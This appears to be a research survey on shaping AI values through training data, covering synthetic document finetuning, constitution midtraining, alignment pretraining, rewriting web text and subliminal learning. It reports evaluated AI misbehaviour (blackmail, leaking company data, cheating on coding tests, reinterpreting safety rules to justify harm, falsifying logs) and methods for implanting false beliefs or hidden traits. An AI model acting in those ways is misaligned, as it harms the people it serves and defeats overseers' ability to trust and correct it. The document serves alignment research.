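Testing six models on two values gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Only one model, Granite, showed a clear effect for both values. In three models, the America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. The researchers did not have all the original data and scoring code, and they trained each version only once, so some of the difference may come from the setup. Still, the effect evidently depends a lot on the model.

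### How developers write the documents

Researchers developed synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to change what models believe about facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. When they compared varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, they concluded that variety was a main reason why a claim carried over to related tasks. A corpus about a constitution therefore needs thousands of texts that differ in form but agree on the model's character. Developers usually produce it in six steps:

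1. Split the constitution into parts that single documents can cover. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the researchers divided their Charter into 12 topics and planned each in two versions, one that works through a case and one that only describes the practice.
2. Choose document types. In Anthropic's pipeline, Claude lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
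3. Draft the documents. Claude can write several documents of one subtype together, which makes repetition less likely. Its instructions rule out dates, links, common surnames and invented facts about the world, because the student would learn those too. Some documents should criticise the constitution, but anything they quote from Claude must fit it.
4. Critique each draft. A new instance of the model checks it against the constitution and looks for oversimplified or misrepresented principles.
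5. Rewrite the draft to fix these problems.
6. Score the results, discard weak documents and remove duplicates.

For the last step, the Charter researchers had a judge model check five things, including whether the document stated the rule correctly and read like a real text. They measured duplication with the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of five-character strings in two documents. They treated documents as near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.72. They also threw out any document that copied 12 consecutive words from the rules, so that the student would not simply memorise one wording. In the main batches, 94,733 of 117,501 documents passed all the checks, or 81%.

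Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted the method for the Gemini 3 Flash model, plans three things before writing a document: which trait it should show, how that trait affects what Gemini does, and how the reader learns why Gemini does it. For instance, someone in the document might quote Gemini's explanation, or the consequences might make the reason clear. The team considers critique and rewriting the most important stage, and advises developers with limited budgets to reserve their best model for it.

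The documents enter training as plain text, without user and assistant turns. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before each document, excluded the tag from the loss, and added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

Researchers disagree about how openly a document should state the value. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, about how Claude does behave, and about AI systems in general. The best ones imitated pretraining text or discussed Claude's constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more indirect design, in which 2,500 documents present animal welfare as something competent institutions routinely consider, without ever telling the model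 to care about animals.

### Model spec midtraining and agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues also tested their method on the agentic misalignment evaluation, where the harmful options included leaking company data. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means, and what Buddhist philosophy teaches about accepting impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about this spec, then on single-turn conversations that complied with it.

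The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, which here meant supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations that follow the spec and include the model's reasoning, but without the documents. The Charter researchers later measured the released models again.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spec training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
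| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is large and robust. On Qwen3, the conversations produced most of the reduction, and adding the documents removed only another three to seven points. On both models, documents alone were much less effective than documents and conversations combined.

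Models trained on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also did better than models trained only on conversations with reasoning. This could matter for oversight, because many developers want to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and training directly on that reasoning may make it less informative.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The models trained on the documents did better at every number of conversations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach similar performance. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations didn't include reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios don't account for the resources the documents required.

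After training on enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 had a misalignment rate near zero with or without the documents. At that point the test can't show whether the documents help, so they may still help in harder situations. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little when a developer trains heavily on reasoning. Each point in this series comes from a single training run.

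Finetuning data in practice is rarely as consistent as theirs. For the reproduction, the Charter researchers replaced some conversations with answers that violated the spec. With 2% of such answers, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. At 20% it reached 67%, as high as with no spec training, so a fairly small amount of bad data removed the documents' protection for this model. Qwen3 deteriorated more slowly and returned to its starting level at 80%.

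### Rules, reasons and subrules

A spec can only state rules, or it can also explain them. Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explanation, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, and the second added the values and reasons behind each one. The third was as long as the second but added more detailed subrules instead of reasons. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

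Reasons and subrules both lowered agentic misalignment compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% with bare rules to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit just by making the spec more detailed, but reasons seem to be better at preventing policy misuse.

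*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found no such advantage. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that again shared five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. In that last version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The models gave the reasons they had learned when asked about their preferences, but they differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty.

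The models also differed little after further RL that rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, they included an argument that their rules did not cover the request, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. Such arguments were about as common from the model whose rules came with reasons as from the others. Li and colleagues call a similar behavior policy misuse, and in their experiment, giving reasons nearly eliminated it.

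The quality of the reasons may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues wrote substantial explanations of why each rule makes sense, whereas national advantage is a weak reason not to help someone make a weapon and doesn't make clear where the rule applies. The training that followed the documents also differed, because Khursheed and colleagues rewarded rule-breaking. They trained on each constitution only once, so they could have missed a moderate effect. So far, the evidence that reasons generalise better than rules comes from one set of specs tested on two related models.

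### Anthropic's constitutional documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues prompted a base model to write stories about AI characters that act in line with Claude's constitution. The stories were meant to counter what Claude had probably learned about AI characters from science fiction, and they did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. Training on 14 million tokens of the stories, followed by SFT on generic chats, significantly reduced misalignment compared with the same SFT alone.

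A further experiment used documents about the constitution itself to test whether the format mattered. Each set of documents had a chat version, in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased document. Every kind of document taught the facts of the constitution better than its chat version and led to fewer invented answers about it. On open-ended questions about values, the documents were only slightly better.

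They hypothesize that models learn most facts from pretraining text and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts. If a chat contains an answer the model has not yet learned as fact, training may teach it that the assistant makes things up about that subject. They say they do not fully understand why the documents work better.

Adding more text reduced misbehaviour. Training on a mixed corpus of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. A large corpus with more emphasis on positive stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour in the test scenarios by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the mixture.

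Many of these stories are about ordinary difficult conversations. The AI character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm while the narration describes its thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues chose these "mental health" themes because a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology. They don't know whether the themes matter or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would be enough.

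A blackmail rate of 19% is still high for a model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about good conduct. Training on the much smaller set of "difficult advice" conversations led to a far lower rate, although the two results use different averages and the second started from a lower rate. Anthropic combines documents with such conversations and RL, and reports that the improvements add to one another.

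To test whether the effect lasts through RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's Haiku class. One had only generic SFT. The other three trained first on the constitutional documents and then on one of three datasets: generic data, data about harmlessness, or answers about the model's own values. All four were then trained with RL in environments that target harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on the misalignment tests, the questions about the constitution, and a light version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. They conclude that the documents and RL reinforce each other.

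That RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged, so it was a fairly easy test of persistence. The researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on their constitutions with a combination of documents, SFT and RL, then used further RL to reward harmful answers. Halfway through this further RL, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same RL. By the end the rates were about equal.

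Some of the character survived. After RL that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short text tasks unlike those in the RL. Their preference for American cheeses mostly lasted, but their preference for American companies often faded. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that OpenAI researchers found the effects of their own midtraining tended to disappear during later training on reasoning.

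After training on Anthropic's documents, the model gave answers that matched the constitution better when a question asked what Claude thinks than when the same question asked "what do you think". This gap remained after SFT on high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it existed even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the character called Claude. Documents written in the third person may contribute to this, since a model can learn what Claude is like without learning that the description applies to itself.

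### Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether these methods would work on a production model from another company. In a June 2026 update that it calls informal, the team reports on two datasets made from the same short list of positive traits. The midtraining set contained Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, written as if they came from a world where Gemini has these traits. The SFT set contained single-turn chats in which the assistant shows a trait without mentioning it.

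The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both sets. For the chats, the team largely followed Anthropic's "difficult advice" pipeline, including the final rewrite of each answer. They also added a useful check of the answer the model gave with no system prompt. If that answer was full of platitudes, they changed the question so that the model had to deal with the details.

The team chose four tests that differ from these chats:

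| Test | What the model faces | Main difference from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | It acts as a therapist while another model plays a client with escalating delusions | Sustained pressure over many turns |
| ODCV | It has tools and strong performance targets that it can meet by violating constraints | Tool use and a conflict between ethics and performance |
| Agentic misalignment | It reads emails that reveal a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy | Tool use and a personal stake |
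| Audit agents | Another model tries for five turns to make it violate a particular trait | An opponent that adapts its strategy |

SFT improved results on all four tests, slightly on some and significantly on others. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the gains from SFT. General capabilities stayed about the same. The team also tried a variant of DPO, because ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers without making the good ones more likely. The variant was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and the team does not recommend it.

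Midtraining worked only after many weeks of failed attempts, which often severely reduced the model's capabilities. The team thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because midtraining a finished chat model can erase skills it learned in SFT. These losses also made test results hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer call a tool will not misuse it, and may even give a false reason for declining. Mixing the synthetic chats with ordinary SFT data reduced this problem. The team also had to find and remove unwanted patterns in the generated text.

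The source document also seems to have mattered. When it was a short list of traits, the generator forced those traits into conversations where they did not belong. The document that worked best also explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to follow the document. The team did not test these choices separately, so its advice lists what changed between the failed and successful attempts.

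### Reciting a value and acting on it

Documents might teach a model to describe good values without making it act on them. The Gemini team asked models abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored how well the answers matched the trait list. Midtraining taught this knowledge much more effectively than SFT alone. But the early midtrained models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so a developer who tested only recall would have stopped too soon.

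Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Among models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly internalised the constitution. However, the models also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Later RL improved recall but not the open-ended answers.

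The Charter experiments show that a model can recite the intended values without acting on them. The model acts as a clerk who assigns trading crews to voyages, either by the Charter's rules or by the lowest price. Of the 8,192 examples used to finetune GLM-4.5-Air after midtraining, 164 conflicted with the midtraining and the rest fitted both motives. Those 164 examples cut Charter-following from 90% to 13%, but the model still recited the Charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit.

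Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. If each of the 164 examples were only 5% more likely under the profit motive, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by about 3,000. Documents can determine which values a model learns when the examples fit several equally well, but they have little effect when the examples clearly fit a different value better.

The effect also depended on the finetuning method. In a Gemma model, Charter documents followed by SFT on examples consistent with both motives raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points compared with a control. With RL on the same task and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, its reasoning often discussed the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but it then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model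 had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Training on documents also produced only partial compliance with rules that finetuning never demonstrated. The finetuning examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses, and the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents only described these two clauses instead of working through cases under them. Some of the benefit of explaining a value may therefore come from examples in the explanation.

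*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows how misleading tests of belief can be. The researchers wanted documents to replace an inoculation prompt, so that a model could learn to cheat on coding tests without becoming misaligned in general. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model adopted this view, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But when it then learned to cheat through RL, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. An ordinary inoculation prompt prevented the misalignment in models that had not trained on the documents.

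In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with particular ethical stances that had no earlier connection to it. After learning to cheat, the models took on those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Slocum and colleagues found a similar limit for facts. Their models held on to plausible false claims even when told that their training had been false. But a model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, then identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

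A constitution contains some claims that fit what a model has already read and others that conflict with it. Claims about how Claude weighs honesty against kindness contradict little that a model has read, so documents should teach them fairly easily. The idea that an AI will calmly accept its own replacement conflicts with decades of fiction. The large gains on agentic misalignment suggest that documents can shift even this expectation, but those models also trained on conversations that supported the same change. Success may also depend on the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports that its documents shaped later learning in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in models of the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion.

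## Rewriting or adding to the pretraining text

Before a model is trained on documents about its constitution, it is trained on a great deal of other text about AI. This includes novels in which machines turn on their makers and papers on how an AI might deceive its overseers. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that models learn from such text how AIs behave, and then behave that way when a prompt tells them they are AIs. If this is right, developers can change the starting point for all later training by removing accounts of bad AI behavior from the pretraining text, adding accounts of good behavior, or rewriting existing text.

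The mechanism would be out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up a claim from descriptions and acts on it in a different setting. A model may never have seen a chat in which an assistant resists being shut down. But if it has read hundreds of stories about AIs that do, it may predict that an assistant would. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this expectation the alignment prior. It is the distribution

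p(action | persona, situation)

from which a base model draws when a prompt asks it to act as a persona such as an AI assistant. The hypothesis needs evidence that pretraining text changes this distribution, but developers also need to know whether the change survives later training.

### Training models from scratch on different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* measures the prior with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the official specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The paper averages the answers over eight versions of each prompt, because small models often favour whichever option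 comes first.

Other language models then wrote about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens, based on 2,671 of the questions. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In each one, an AI in a similar situation takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so that it could test whether the effect carried over to them.

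The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. In the arms that used them, the added documents made up about 1% of the text. For another arm, the team used a keyword list to remove almost a tenth of the web text, including any document that named a well-known fictional rogue AI or a major AI company, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, and the filter also removed documents such as a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. This arm therefore tests the absence of nearly all discussion of AI, good or bad.

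The team also trained versions with the documents included only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions that had matching documents.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
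| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents at the end only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. On the textbook questions, adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, while filtering lowered it to 22%. One likely reason is that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, while many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it.

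Let m₀ be the misalignment rate without added documents and m_d the rate with them. The share of the effect that survives finetuning is

(m₀ − m_d after finetuning) / (m₀ − m_d before finetuning)

This comes to 61% for aligned documents added throughout training, 28% for those added only in midtraining, and 45% for those added at the end. These figures are rough because the prompts differed slightly before and after finetuning and the team trained each model only once. Still, documents added late changed the base model more and then lost more of their effect.

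Spreading misaligned documents throughout training slightly raised the base model's misalignment rate on the matching questions, but not on the textbook ones. After finetuning, this model behaved better than the one trained on unchanged text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Misaligned documents added late in training did make the finetuned models worse, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers have no clear explanation for why the timing reversed the effect.

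The tests also resemble the documents. Long stories about virtuous AIs, most of them set outside such high-stakes situations, helped less than the main documents. The researchers acknowledge that this may be mainly because the main documents are similar to the test questions. Ordinary open models can also do well on these questions. OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 17.3% of the time, and 7.7% of the time with a system prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned documents throughout did so 13.2% of the time without the prompt and 9.3% with it. The comparison is not controlled, because OLMo 2 had different training data at every stage. Still, it is unclear how much the documents would add to better finetuning.

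The added documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their effect persisted through a further 728 million tokens of training on coding and multiple-choice questions. The team did not test RL, which most leading developers now use heavily.

### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills part of this gap. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training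 because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The three models did equally well on two capability tests.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the aligned copy did best and the misaligned copy did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which resemble the documents slightly less. During RL, the scores of the aligned copy and the baseline stayed about the same or fell slightly, while the misaligned copy's score rose and then fell.

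The researchers next used seven chat tests that looked less like the documents. One measured compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Another had the models continue anonymized real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies. The aligned and misaligned copies scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The aligned copy did better on a version of the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark about difficult trade-offs in human well-being.

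Both copies also did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, since a model that imitates the AIs it reads about should get worse after reading 230,000 accounts of bad ones. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about either aligned or misaligned AI may make alignment more salient to the model, which could then learn good conduct faster during RL. The same explanation could fit the model in *Alignment Pretraining* that read misaligned documents from the start and ended up better than its baseline. No one has tested this explanation directly in either case.

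The agentic tests measured whether the models secretly broke rules, underperformed on purpose, or cheated on coding tasks that nobody could solve honestly. The aligned copy did best on tests of collusion with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. The three copies' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further RL affected alignment more than the training documents did, even though none of that RL concerned safety.

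These results count against one method, adding fictional scenarios late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think that the effects would have lasted better if the documents had been added earlier, and the researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They also did not check whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests. If the documents did, some of the improvement over the baseline might disappear in real use.

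### Why Anthropic found a lasting effect

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution still improved behaviour after RL. The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI takes a good or bad action | The same scenarios | Documents about Claude's constitution and character |
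| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini | Haiku class |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety data mostly about misuse | SFT and RL for reasoning, no safety data | SFT with varying amounts of safety data, then RL aimed at harmlessness |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests | Agentic misalignment, questions about the constitution, a broader assessment |
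| Effect after later training | Smaller, but still large | Clear on the questions, inconsistent in chat, absent on average in agentic tests | Remained throughout RL |

The first two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found an effect on the two-option questions. The effect faded on other tests, but only OpenAI ran those. It might also have faded for the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, but they weren't capable enough to take those tests.

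OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more clearly, because both used agentic tests. But the only scenario they share is blackmail, where OpenAI's aligned copy did better than both the misaligned copy and the baseline. The two companies may therefore have found the same effect on blackmail, one that doesn't extend to OpenAI's other tests.

The content of the documents could also explain the difference. OpenAI's documents are about invented systems, such as a data centre monitor called Astra. A model can learn what Astra does without learning anything about itself, so these examples may have little effect on its own persona. Anthropic's documents describe Claude by name and explain the values behind its conduct. Those explanations could guide Claude in situations the documents don't cover.

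Later training is at least as plausible an explanation. Anthropic's RL rewarded the conduct that its documents described, while OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers. Other results suggest that RL weakens the documents' effect when it doesn't reward the conduct they describe. In the Charter experiments of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the documents made much less difference after RL than after SFT. When the models reasoned in writing, the midtrained one started with a moderate advantage in following the Charter, which 256 steps of RL reduced slightly. The same paper cites Cho and colleagues, who found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure.

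To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the documents and the later training independently. They would midtrain three copies of a single base model, one on scenario documents, one on constitution documents and one on ordinary web text, using the same number of tokens for each. They would then train two versions of each copy, one with RL for reasoning only and one with RL that also rewards harmlessness, and run OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests on all six resulting models.

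If content matters most, the constitution documents should keep their advantage under both kinds of RL. If later training matters most, both sets of documents should keep their effect when RL rewards harmlessness and lose it otherwise. For a set of documents d, the contribution of the harmlessness training is

[m(none, harmless) − m(d, harmless)] − [m(none, reasoning) − m(d, reasoning)]

where m is the misalignment rate for a given choice of documents and RL. A positive value means that the documents help more when RL rewards harmlessness. The experiment would need several runs of each model, because most of the existing results come from single runs. It would also need tests on which no model scores close to zero, or else the benefit of the documents could seem to vanish simply because RL had left little room for improvement. *Alignment midtraining for animals* applies the same principle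 to format, by comparing documents with question-and-answer pairs that have similar content.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the existing text, rather than adding 1% new text and leaving the rest as it was. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests and to keep refusing them after further training.

They began by giving each web page a risk score from 0 to 5. Two classifiers scored every page and the higher score counted, so that fewer harmful pages would slip through. What happened next depended on the score:

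- **Score 0:** the page stayed in the data.
- **Scores 1 to 3:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page, adding context and explaining why the subject is sensitive. Twelve prompts asked for different formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewritten pages came to about 100 billion tokens.
- **Scores 4 and 5:** a model turned the page into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. A model then rewrote these dialogues as articles on why the conduct is wrong, which the researchers call moral education.

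They also inserted a special tag, a variant of the labels in conditional pretraining, at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, then instruction-tuned them all on a mix that included safety examples. At this point even the model pretrained on raw web text fulfilled almost no harmful requests. The difference between the models appeared after a little more finetuning on grade-school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but often weakens refusals.

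| Pretraining text | Attack success after finetuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including tags | 8.4% |

When Maini and colleagues removed every risky page, the model became less safe, probably because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. Filtering lowered misalignment in the base model in *Alignment Pretraining*, but *Alignment Pretraining* removed discussion of AI and tested what an AI would do, while Maini and colleagues removed dangerous content and tested whether the model would help with it. In both studies, text that described bad conduct and explained what was wrong with it worked better than leaving the subject out.

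The timing of the tags also mattered. When the researchers introduced them only in finetuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as when they introduced them in pretraining. This is good evidence that some safety training holds up better when it comes early, at least in a model this small. The table gives weaker evidence about the separate ingredients, because each row adds to the one before. Moral education might have had a larger or smaller effect if the researchers had added it first. The paper is inconsistent about side effects. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

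One of the paper's examples shows how rewriting can remove facts. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the three victims and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The passage printed in the paper adds a moral judgement but omits the date, the town and the souvenirs. A model trained on many such rewrites could learn the right attitude to historical events while knowing less about them. The standard tests would hardly detect this, because they cover few of the facts that a rewrite might drop.

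### The proposal to rewrite human knowledge with Grok

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed rewriting on a much larger scale. He wrote on X that his company xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* includes the text of his post.

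Musk had political as well as technical reasons. According to Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025), he had said that existing models suffer from an ideological "mind virus". He also invited X users to submit "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant politically incorrect claims that he considered true.

Part of the case for the proposal is sound. Web text contains many errors, and developers already filter and rewrite it. Maini and colleagues had a small model rewrite 100 billion tokens without asking the people who wrote the pages. Leaving the corpus alone is not neutral, because the web over-represents some countries, languages and opinions, and a model will learn those proportions. A developer who believes existing models lean to one side has a legitimate reason to correct the data.

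Whether rewriting would make the corpus more accurate depends on the rewriter. Suppose that a share e of the claims in a corpus is false, and that the rewriter corrects a fraction f of the false claims but spoils a fraction c of the true ones. The new share of false claims is

e′ = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)c

so rewriting helps only if ef > (1 − e)c. If 5% of claims are false and the rewriter corrects 60% of them, it must spoil fewer than 3.2% of the true ones. The better the original corpus, the harder it is to improve. The new errors may also do more damage than the old ones. Thousands of authors make different mistakes and contradict one another, which gives a student some chance to work out who is right. A single rewriter tends to make the same mistake everywhere, and if developers discard the originals, nothing in the corpus will contradict it.

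People also disagree about whether many claims are errors. The formula does not apply to these claims, and "deleting errors" then means choosing a side. Critics of the proposal focused on who would choose. According to Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the proposal to Orwell's *1984* and warned against rewriting history to fit personal views. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* points to an incident four months earlier, when an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said that nobody had authorised it.

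Users eventually discovered that instruction, and the company could remove it by editing a few lines. The same kind of judgement applied to pretraining text would be spread over billions of sentences and much harder to find or undo. This objection applies to any developer that rewrites a corpus in private, whether or not it shares Musk's politics, and even if most people share its values. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly warns that bad actors could use any method of shaping values. Openness would answer part of the objection. Maini and colleagues published their classifier, prompts and rewritten datasets, so anyone who dislikes the rewritten Duluth caption can see which instructions produced it and write better ones.

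## Traits that pass through filtered data

Publishing a dataset lets other people read it and object to its values, but readers can miss traits that the text's meaning does not reveal. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from text that another model generated, even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. A developer could therefore remove every objectionable sentence from a dataset and still pass on some of the generating model's values.

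### Number sequences and favourite animals

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the generator that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The generator then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
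2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. A copy of the original model, without the cat prompt, trains on the remaining numbers.
4. The researchers ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and student, training on 10,000 number sequences raised the share of answers that mentioned cats from 9.5% to 39%. The preference can also show up when nobody asks about animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the generator's animal in everyday answers.

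In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from a model with no special preference. These students lost about as much general language ability as the other students but did not acquire the preference, so training on numbers is not enough to cause it.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the generator wrote code or reasoning traces, and when it had learned its trait through finetuning instead of a prompt. The traits included love of animals and misaligned behaviour. The results were strong and consistent for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen, preferences for only four animals transferred. Transfer through numbers largely failed when the student came from a different base model, so the numbers do not seem to contain a message that any model could decode. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain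 Evans, one of the researchers, discussed the idea that the numbers carry a "fingerprint" specific to one model.

The effect extends to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a generator to predict the outputs of a small, random neural network. No student could have learned this task in pretraining, but the skill still passed to a student through unrelated data.
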